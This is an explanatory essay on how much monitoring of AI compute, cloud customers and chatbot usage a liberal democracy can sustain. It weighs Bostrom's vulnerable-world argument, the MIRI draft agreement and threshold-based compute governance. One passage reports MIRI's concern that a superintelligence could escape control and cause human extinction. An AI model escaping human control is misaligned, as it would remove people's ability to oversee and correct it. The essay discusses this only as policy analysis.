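# How much monitoring of AI compute and use a liberal democracy can sustain

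## What AI monitoring covers and what it would mean to sustain it

AI monitoring means keeping records of the computing power behind AI systems, of the customers who rent or buy access to it, and of what people ask the systems to do. Companies already keep all these records, for billing and security as much as for safety, and governments have begun to demand some of them. Officials want to know who could train a model that helps with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and whether rival states are getting restricted chips. A government can also use these records to see what its own citizens are working on and worrying about. Views on this trade-off fall roughly into three groups: people who want extensive monitoring, people who would monitor only the largest computing sites, and people who would rather nobody built such systems at all.

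### Compute, FLOP and TPP

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models, and by extension the chips that supply it. The size of a training run, the stage at which a model learns from data, is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it performs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and that training the later Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26, roughly twenty times as much.

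The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, attaches legal duties to these totals. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", which bring stricter duties, once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 published models at or above that threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, so a fixed threshold covers more developers every year even if the law doesn't change. Outsiders' estimates of training compute are also imprecise. When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI infers the figure from the model's test scores, and in its own check these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

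Total processing performance (TPP), the unit in US export rules, rates chips instead of training runs. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If the chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Tom's Hardware gives the example of AMD's MI325X, which performs 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second and so has a TPP of 20,800. A regulator can add up the TPP of all the chips in a data centre and set a limit for the whole site. The US remote-access rule of November 2026, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), uses a limit of 12 million, or about 580 MI325X chips. At full listed speed, 580 of these chips would need five months to reach 10^25 FLOP, and at 40 percent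 of that speed they would need more than a year.

### Why computing is easier to observe than software

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone with a copy can make another at almost no cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Compute, by contrast, depends on chips that someone has to manufacture, ship and plug in, and that only one customer can use at a time.

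Advanced AI chips also come from very few firms. Sastry and colleagues report that in 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips, that it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and that Nvidia designed over 90 percent of the graphics processors in data centres. Those shares may have shifted since. Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

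Monitoring can also cover data centers, which can cost tens of billions of dollars each. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the biggest AI site can draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, while the city of San Diego averages about 800. Epoch AI finds these sites through satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and often estimates their power from the cooling equipment visible outside. Its *AI Data Centers* (2026) listed 75 sites by August 2026. A government with powers of inspection can presumably do better than a private research group using public sources. However, sites under about 100 megawatts are harder to find, and satellite images do not show what the machines inside are computing.

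The advantage also fades once training ends, because a finished model is a file that can be copied. Sastry and colleagues point out that a single copy runs on relatively little hardware, so after a leak or a public release it is extremely difficult to tell which computers are running the model.

### The three points of monitoring

Monitoring can take place at the level of the hardware, the customer's account or the conversation. Metadata records that an activity took place, who did it and how much of it they did. Content is what someone said or computed.

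| Point of monitoring | Who holds the records | Whom they touch | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chip makers, cloud companies, data-centre operators | Tens of leading developers, plus other large users | Metadata |
| Customer identity | Cloud companies and AI companies | From a few large customers to every account holder, depending on the rule | Metadata |
| Use of the models | AI companies | Around a billion people at OpenAI alone | Content and metadata |

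The companies that train the best-known models mostly rent their hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A government could therefore ask OpenAI's cloud providers how much compute the company is using.

A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required cloud companies to report identifying details about foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a law review note, lists those details: name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. If cloud companies had to verify every account, they would collect the same information about a student renting one server for a weekend.

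Records of use are the most personal. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) reports a discussion among companies and civil-society groups in which Matt O'Shaughnessy, a technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, noted that AI companies may keep prompts, whole conversation histories and their own inferences about a user. People sometimes tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine. The records can also cover people who never signed up. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, OpenAI's US privacy policy of September 2026 allows the company to keep the address books that users connect.

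The boundary between metadata and content is less firm than it appears in the table. Lu observes that the 2024 proposal required cloud companies to flag training runs by what the resulting model might be capable of. Chip counts and hours are not enough to determine that, so somebody would have had to examine the training data or the model itself, and the metadata rule would have come to cover content.

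### What a training run and a chat leave behind

Suppose a company rents 20,000 MI325X chips from a cloud company for two months and gets 40 percent of their listed speed. The run would total about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU threshold, on hardware with a combined TPP of 416 million. The cluster would need roughly 30 megawatts, based on the ratio of power to computing capacity in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, so a satellite survey might well miss it. The run would still appear in the cloud company's records, which show how many chips the customer used and for how long, and the account file has the customer's name, contacts and payments.

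The run leaves a large trace in the compute records and a clear one in the customer file, but the cloud company may be unable to read any of its content, including the training data. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offer encryption with keys that the customer can keep. They also offer "confidential computing", which shields data inside isolated hardware even while the chip is working on it. Lu found no public indication that these companies examine the models their customers train.

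A woman who asks ChatGPT whether a lump in her breast needs a doctor can't be identified from compute records, because her question shares its chips with many others. Her account is more informative. OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2024) listed name, contact information, date of birth, payment information and transaction history among the details it collected from account holders, along with their prompts. The service also logs her IP address, her browser and the time of her request, under a clause reproduced by ConductAtlas (2026). If she connected an AI agent to her email or browser, the system might also have access to her private messages, browsing history and login credentials, as Abdalla notes. If she instead downloaded an open-weight model and asked it on her own laptop, no company would hold a record of the question.

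Compute records are useful for finding large projects, such as training runs, and reveal almost nothing about private individuals. Usage logs, which include chats, do expose individuals, but they contain little about a developer's unreleased model.

### Bulk and targeted, company and state

Bulk collection gathers data on many people, most of whom are not suspected of anything, so that someone can search it later. Targeted collection begins with a person, account or site chosen beforehand for a stated reason. A register of every data centre above a certain size is bulk in form, because it lists sites whether or not they are under suspicion, but it mostly describes machines and corporations. An archive of everyone's chats is also bulk collection, whatever the company's reason for keeping it, and is much more intrusive because it records what people say.

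A warrant for one named account is targeted access to that archive. Investigators can also start with a prompt and seek the unknown person who typed it. In a US child-safety case that Abdalla describes, a suspect had shared his ChatGPT prompts with an undercover officer, and the government used them in a warrant to have OpenAI identify him. That warrant sought one specific user. Riana Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2025), asked what would happen if prosecutors found a judge willing to sign a broader one, and how far back OpenAI could search its users' histories for a given phrase. Such a search would have a stated reason, but it would cover the conversations of people whom nobody suspects.

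Company monitoring and state access are separate steps, and United States law sets different conditions for access to different records. OpenAI's law-enforcement policy (2025) requires a subpoena or court order for non-content data and a warrant or its equivalent for content. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 government requests for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, up from 224, 75 and 10 in the previous six months. A growing user base may explain part of the increase, and the totals remain very small relative to a billion users.

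OpenAI discloses far more information without a request. In the same half-year, it sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, and it refers some users to the police on its own initiative. US law requires platforms to report abuse material they discover, but Lu cites an appeals court that distinguished this from a duty to search for it. OpenAI chooses to search, and it largely chooses how long to keep conversations. O'Shaughnessy argues in Abdalla that a government can obtain only what a company has retained and can link to a user. Product design therefore limits what the state can later obtain.

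### Four tests of whether monitoring is sustainable

A liberal democracy limits state power by law, leaves people a private life they do not have to account for, and lets voters replace the government. Such a country can sustain monitoring that passes four tests.

The first requirement is that the monitoring detects what it is meant to detect. Everyone being monitored loses some privacy, and a government cannot justify that loss if it gains no security. This requirement also covers false alarms, because each one puts an innocent person or company under investigation.

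Monitoring must also be no more intrusive than its purpose requires. In a liberal state, an authority that interferes with people must justify doing so, and people who expect officials to read their questions may stop asking them. If counting chips is enough for the purpose, reading prompts is too intrusive, even when the law permits it.

Independent bodies must be able to enforce the limits. Much monitoring is secret, so voters have to rely on a court, commissioner or committee to judge it. That body needs to see what the agency actually collects and be able to stop violations. Without these powers, there can be years of unnoticed function creep, in which a system is used for purposes other than the one that justified it.

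Finally, a later government or parliament must be able to end the monitoring and delete the data. Otherwise, voters cannot end it by electing a new government. President Biden's 2023 executive order called for cloud companies to report certain foreign training runs, and the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. This is only weak evidence that monitoring can be ended, because the reporting rule was still a draft. Agencies that have relied on a data source for ten years will defend it harder.

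Sastry and colleagues propose guardrails that overlap with these tests. They would exempt small-scale computing, use privacy-preserving techniques, impose controls in advance only for risks that justify them, periodically review the list of controlled technology, and attach substantive and procedural safeguards to every control. These guardrails cover intrusion well but enforcement less fully, and enforcement depends almost entirely on who applies the safeguards and what powers they have.

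"Dystopian control", in these terms, is monitoring that reaches the content of most people's AI use, that no independent body can restrain, and that voters cannot end. Passing the detection test would make such a system worse, because it could then recognise dissidents' prompts. Failing only one test is less serious. A useless chip register, for example, wastes money, but a parliament can repeal it. The harder case is a system that passes all four tests under the government that builds it but later comes under a government that wants to exceed its limits.

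## The case for extensive monitoring

People who want extensive monitoring accept the risk that a later government might abuse it because they are more afraid of a very destructive, easy-to-use technology in a society that can't see who is using it. The best-known version of this argument is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which takes its examples mostly from nuclear weapons and biology. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, have since applied similar reasoning to AI chips in a draft international agreement.

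### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than any special care, and he notes that a technology cannot be un-invented.

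Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment begins with Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom supposes that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. A government that learned this could ban nuclear physics, but it couldn't explain the ban without giving the secret away, and some of the physicists who lost their jobs would guess the reason. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would destroy many cities. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, states keep control through paid informants, police raids on homes, continuous digital monitoring and harsh punishments, such as executing people on the spot for possessing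 banned materials.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose. The world has no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And human motives vary so much that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them too. Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question,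 but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Nick Bostrom argues for surveillance after ruling out other remedies. He argues that ending all research would itself be a catastrophe, that secrecy fails once somebody else makes the same discovery, and that deterrence does not work on people who don't mind getting caught. Even halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might lower the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because some technologies would need only one willing user. He therefore turns to "preventive policing", the ability to spot and stop an attack while someone is still preparing it. Domestic surveillance would do much less about governments that have reasons to strike first, so he proposes stronger global governance to deal with them.

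### The freedom tag

Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a "freedom tag", a name he says is deliberately Orwellian. Everyone would have to wear this device around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI would interpret the video and sound in real time and pass anything suspicious to an officer at a "patriot monitoring station", who could speak to the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People could take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. The authorities would not need to break encryption or ask an AI company for its chat logs, because the cameras would record whatever the wearer typed.

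Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of global GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumption about future prices, not an estimate for an actual design. He thinks savings on crime and policing could exceed the cost.

He also warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people more guarded in what they say. He would consider building it in advance without using it fully, since a working system would take years to construct and a new danger might leave only hours or days to respond. But he concedes that this creates the means for "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests, as one safeguard, requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates. He reaches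 no overall verdict, and says it might be prudent to start with narrower measures such as tracking dangerous biological materials and checking the customers of biotechnology suppliers. A reader can therefore accept his reason for surveillance without supporting the tag.

### The premises of the argument

Applied to a government deciding how much to monitor, the argument has five premises:

1. Technology will allow individuals or small groups to cause mass harm. (Empirical)
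2. Some of the people who could do this will try, whatever the punishment. (Empirical)
3. Defences will not keep up with the means of attack. (Empirical)
4. Prevention therefore requires monitoring of nearly everyone who could attack. (Empirical)
5. Preventing devastation is worth the lost privacy and the added risk of tyranny. (A value judgement that also depends on how large the two risks are)

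The historical evidence is strongest for the second premise. Bostrom points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Neither killed on the scale he has in mind, which suggests that mass destruction was still hard for small groups at the time. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts the first premise, that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way. People who would rather invest in resilience dispute the third, because they think defences can do much more than this argument allows.

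### Why coverage matters

The fourth premise rests partly on arithmetic. If each of N capable actors causes a catastrophe with probability p in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is (1-p)^N. In a note, Bostrom makes the general point that as the number of independent actors grows, the probability that at least one of them acts approaches certainty.

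Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 actors who each have a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. Now suppose monitoring stops every attempt by the actors it covers and none by the rest.

| Share of actors covered | Actors left uncovered | Chance of catastrophe in one year | Chance within ten years |
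|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99% | 10 | 1.0% | 9.5% |

In this example, ten years with 90 percent coverage carry as much risk as one year with no coverage. If the technology then spread to 100,000 people, even 99 percent coverage would leave 1,000 of them uncovered and bring the yearly risk back to 63 percent. Real systems would probably do worse, because people planning an attack look for gaps in coverage.

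By the same formula, keeping the technology from 90 percent of these actors lowers the risk as much as perfectly monitoring 90 percent of them, so restricting access could be an alternative to monitoring everyone. Access to glass and batteries can't be restricted this way, but access to something scarce might be. The result also depends heavily on p, each actor's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. If p is one in a million, 1,000 unmonitored actors would cause a catastrophe in about one year out of a thousand, and monitoring them all would be much harder to justify.

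### The MIRI draft agreement

AI chips are scarce enough for a government to try limiting who can use them in large numbers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft agreement on this basis, to be led by the United States and China. They worry mainly that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could escape control and cause human extinction. In their view, this could happen even if the developer intended no harm, so every project capable of building such a system is a danger. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months.

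Proponents of extensive monitoring don't expect defences to be enough. For example, cyber defenders might eventually secure all critical infrastructure, but attackers could have capable AI before then.

| What the draft covers | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions such as medical technology |
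| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Chip clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Registration and a monitored facility |

The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for stricter duties, and GPT-4's estimated training compute is about 21 times the ban's threshold. The limit for chip clusters is a TPP of about 253,000, roughly one forty-seventh of the limit in the US remote-access rule. That is equivalent to sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many, but university laboratories might. Scher and colleagues chose this limit partly because sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They admit that clusters of under 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

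Governments would have 120 days to register the covered clusters, with their locations and, where available, serial numbers, and would update the list at least every 90 days. The technical body that runs the system would have to approve every transfer of chips. Verification inside the facilities could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and devices that can switch chips off remotely. If a government suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a "challenge inspection", and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 a year. But challenge inspections require consensus on an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Both countries would also use their own intelligence services to check on each other.

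Monitoring under the draft would cover content as well as metadata. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to give the technical body access to all the code and training data, and both US and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run in writing, on site. Scher and colleagues recognise that the data may include health records or trade secrets, so they would log all access by inspectors and forbid inspectors to remove any data.

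The draft also restricts research, and this is the part closest to the monitoring of people that Bostrom describes. Officials could interview researchers, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in selected organisations. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, though about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. Scher and colleagues want these restrictions because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. After four years, a result that once took 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10^22, or nine days on 16 H100s. Eventually home computers would be enough. They call monitoring those "certainly not morally desirable", and in effect would closely monitor thousands of researchers to avoid it.

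That bargain depends on stopping early. Once a model is dangerous to use, not just to develop further, governments would have to monitor what people do with it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be more invasive. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. AI systems have since taken over a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so an agreement signed now would probably have to cover some uses too.

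MIRI's *Summary* (2026) and the conference version that Scher and colleagues published in July 2026 keep the same numerical limits on training and clusters. The *Summary* also describes a gradual route, in which the two countries first track chips and research at home, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits. A follow-up on enforcement, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), takes no position on which research to restrict, so the number of people who would be monitored remains unsettled. *The Closing Window* (2026) uses the same plan to argue for keeping the option of restraint open, on the ground that containing dangerous models may be far harder than never training them.

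### The authors' answer on tyranny

Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and records on researchers, but they consider the present course more dangerous. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the most powerful technology in the world. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and inspects nuclear facilities, and that narrow legal authority, multilateral control and transparency could limit abuse.

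This is a reasonable reply to someone who would otherwise let the race continue, but it doesn't help a democracy choose between this agreement and a milder one. The examples of existing surveillance show that governments can do such things, but not that they do them safely. The multilateral control would also belong, at first, to two governments, one of which is not a democracy. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten the compute limits or widen the list of restricted research for thirty days without the council's approval. An election alone would not end the monitoring quickly, because leaving would take a year's notice, according to MIRI, and in that time the other members could act to ensure that the departing country kept no capacity to pursue superintelligence.

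### Replies to Bostrom on the watchers

Hanson warns against relying too heavily on governance, and Bostrom himself quotes a more specific objection by Julian Sanchez, a critic of government surveillance. Sanchez imagined a system of compulsory home cameras that officials switched on only with a warrant and used lawfully for years. He argued that the system would still be hard to dismantle, and too powerful if it "fell into the hands of people" who would misuse it through panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement. Control of even nuclear weapons can change hands. Bostrom notes that during the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

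Honest watchers can also make mistakes. If one person in a million is planning an attack, a system that wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000 produces a hundred innocent suspects for every real one. Bostrom expects that the public would accept imprisoning people at about that ratio after losing a few cities, but doing so would be much harder to defend before any such attack. Harsh policing could also radicalise people, adding to the group it was meant to stop.

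Bostrom replies to the concern about totalitarianism that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. This is possible, but a government that panicked later would inherit the careful system, and the system's safeguards would have to survive the same emergency. A black ball with no defence would also require monitoring indefinitely, so the risk of abuse would accumulate. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that people willing to abuse the system take control of it, the chance over fifty years is about 39 percent. That rate is invented, like the ones in the coverage example, but the two calculations have the same form.

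A democracy could not easily opt out of such monitoring. Bostrom writes that if a danger could kill billions after a single release, a state that refused the necessary controls, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would be "a delinquent member of the international community". Other states would have grounds for complaint, and an effective global authority could overrule it. Its voters would then be unable to end the monitoring by changing their government.

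## The case for monitoring only large-scale computing

A government needs to monitor nearly everyone only if nearly anyone could cause a catastrophe. If building a dangerous AI model takes industrial-scale computing, officials can monitor the few companies that have it and leave everybody else alone. Sastry and colleagues set out this middle position in detail, although they disagree about which of the measures in their paper would be desirable.

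Under these measures, owners of very large clusters would report their location and power, and developers and cloud companies would report very large training runs. Chip makers and resellers might record each transfer of an advanced AI chip in a register. Cloud companies would verify the customers who buy the most compute, as Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023. Most people would never encounter these measures. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. They put the cost of renting enough compute for a run of 10^26 FLOP, the main threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, at no less than $100 million, though the prices they list imply about $500 million.

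### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than anything else that goes into an AI model. It is detectable, because large-scale AI needs big buildings with a lot of power and cooling. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and add up their speeds. And a handful of firms control its supply chain. They rate compute, the other inputs and the finished model as follows:

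| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

They also think, as a matter of principle, that civil liberties such as privacy and freedom of association rightly limit how far a government can control what skilled people do. The MIRI draft's monitoring of researchers would go against that principle.

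These ratings show that governments can regulate chips. Whether chips are the right thing to regulate depends on how closely training compute tracks danger.

### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Governments already monitor uranium in this way. Miners extract ore, processors turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into fuel for reactors or, with more enrichment, for bombs. Sastry and colleagues compare this process to making chips in factories and using them in data centres to train models. Both are slow and expensive and depend on an input that is hard to produce.

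Nuclear safeguards are largely a form of accounting. National regulators and the International Atomic Energy Agency record who produces nuclear material, where it goes and how its owners use and dispose of it, and they check the records with inspections, serial numbers and remote monitoring. They pay particular attention to enrichment capacity, which determines a country's "breakout time", the shortest time in which it could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A compute regulator could similarly use the number and speed of the chips at a site to calculate the shortest time in which the site could complete a training run of a given size.

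Nuclear accounting is an attractive model for a liberal democracy because it covers material and sites, so an inspector can check a uranium inventory without knowing what any citizen has said to another. Chips may be even easier to account for in one respect, since some steps in their supply chain have only one company. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, controls for their possible military use.

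The comparison fails in other respects, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect at a port. A capable model has many more uses than enriched uranium. The most serious difference is that a bomb design is of little use without the material, while anyone with moderate skill can run a downloaded model without repeating its training. If a developer publishes a dangerous model, even an accurate register of chips won't stop it from spreading. The nuclear record is also mixed. No terrorist has used a nuclear weapon in almost eighty years, but North Korea built one, and governments developed the safeguards piecemeal, often after crises.

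Unlike a drum of yellowcake, a data centre may hold personal information, such as medical records and private messages. Counting its chips reveals none of this, but finding out what they are being used for might. Sastry and colleagues warn that crude monitoring of workloads could be "potentially disastrous" for privacy and human rights. To address a related problem in nuclear arms control, engineers have developed "information barriers" that let an inspector confirm a warhead is genuine without learning its design.

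### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) generalises this idea. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces a prior decision about who can learn what, when, and what they can do with it. Ideally, it reveals only the answer to an agreed question. One of the paper's examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without anyone seeing what is in it.

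In an ordinary inspection, the owner of the data can't control what happens to it once the inspector has a copy (the copy problem). The relevant fact also usually comes with irrelevant ones, as when a bartender checking a customer's age sees the address on her ID (the bundling problem). A trusted third party can help with both problems, but it then holds all the data and needs supervision itself (the recursive oversight problem).

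Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a company's unreleased model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The company wants to keep the model secret, and the regulator wants to keep its test questions secret. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, describe how outside scrutiny of a model could use the five components of structured transparency, which would apply here as follows:

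1. Input privacy: the test runs without the regulator getting a copy of the model or the company seeing the questions.
2. Output privacy: the regulator gets a score and cannot work backwards from it to the model's design.
3. Input verification: the company proves that it submitted the model it plans to release, and not a safer version.
4. Output verification: the regulator can confirm that the score came from its own test, run without changes.
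5. Flow governance: neither side can change the question alone, because a court or another independent body also has to approve.

Sastry and colleagues suggest that a regulator might receive only a single bit of information about a computation, showing whether it complied with the rules.

The technology was immature when these papers came out. Homomorphic encryption, which allows data to be processed while encrypted, needs heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks, and both papers reported a lack of general-purpose software. The political limitation is harder to fix. Trask and colleagues call the tools "morally agnostic" and ask for whom a given flow of information is ideal. A government could search everyone's chats for a phrase used by protesters, learn only the names of the people who typed it, and still meet every privacy and verification requirement on the list. Flow governance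 is the only component that could stop such a search, and only if the independent body can refuse it.

### Warnings and guardrails

Sastry and colleagues describe compute governance as a "double-edged sword" that could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. A regulator's records of who is training which models would be valuable to foreign spies and commercial rivals, and an official who left to work for one company could take its competitors' secrets along. Hackers could exploit devices for switching off chips remotely. Powerful companies might also capture the regulator and use it against competitors.

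They propose several guardrails to keep the system small. Statutes would limit, where possible, which firms a regulator can supervise and what information it can request. There would also be judicial review, inspectors general, protection for whistle-blowers and public reports. Regulators would review their thresholds at least once a year and could raise or lower them. They would impose controls in advance only for harms so large that nobody could pay compensation afterwards. The statutory limit on information is probably the most useful guardrail for civil liberties, because a government that wanted to go from collecting chip counts to collecting prompts would have to ask the legislature in public.

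### What a high threshold misses

People who favour extensive monitoring object that dangerous models will not always need this much compute, and they have new evidence. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he added that much recent progress came from better algorithms and that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone could miss capable models. He said reliance on that threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation.

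The pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute, since unmonitored clusters might soon be enough. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. A run of 10^25 FLOP also still takes hundreds of advanced chips about a year. McCandlish's figures are therefore a good argument against a threshold of 10^26, but a weaker one against monitoring large sites.

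A model can also improve after its main training. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that using much more compute for inference, the stage at which a model answers questions, could "derail" governance by training thresholds. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested this with published benchmark scores. On a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens (chunks of text) to match the score that models trained with ten times as much compute reached with 111,300. The gains from extra tokens also levelled off in every period he examined. He concludes that training thresholds are still viable, but he is less confident about the risk that a model could generate high-quality data for training a better one. He found that the cost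 of running one set of benchmarks was falling about 73-fold a year, which makes such data much cheaper to produce.

Other methods need little compute from the start. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, and that developers can copy much of a large model's ability into a smaller one. Specialised models can also need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took less than 10^23 FLOP. The 2023 executive order therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained on biological sequences.

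Supporters of thresholds reply that they never meant compute to be the only test. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, describes a threshold as a trigger for closer evaluation, not the sole basis for deciding which rules apply to a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds a view emerging among researchers that training thresholds are useful for a first screening but cannot stand alone. McCandlish wants regulators to consider a model's abilities and how fast AI accelerates research, as well as compute.

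No other measure is ready to replace compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that it does not reflect the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems.

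Sastry and colleagues also reply, more fundamentally, that although a given ability gets cheaper every year, the most capable models keep needing more compute, so the largest developers should encounter most new dangers first. Monitoring them would give everyone else a warning and some time to prepare defences. The two camps disagree about whether those defences would keep up. The case for extensive monitoring assumes they would not, in which case the warning would only delay the harm. The argument also works poorly for cheap biological models, which a small laboratory could build first.

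### Whether the threshold would stay high

Civil libertarians worry about the opposite, that governments will respond to every missed danger by monitoring more people. The proposed thresholds already vary very widely. The costs below use the rental prices that Sastry and colleagues listed in early 2024, and the same computing should cost less now.

| Training threshold | Where it appears | Approximate rental cost |
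|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | US executive order of 2023 | $520 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act; Anthropic's advice since June 2026 | $52 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban in the MIRI draft | $5.2 million |
| 10^22 FLOP | Advance approval in the MIRI draft | $52,000 |

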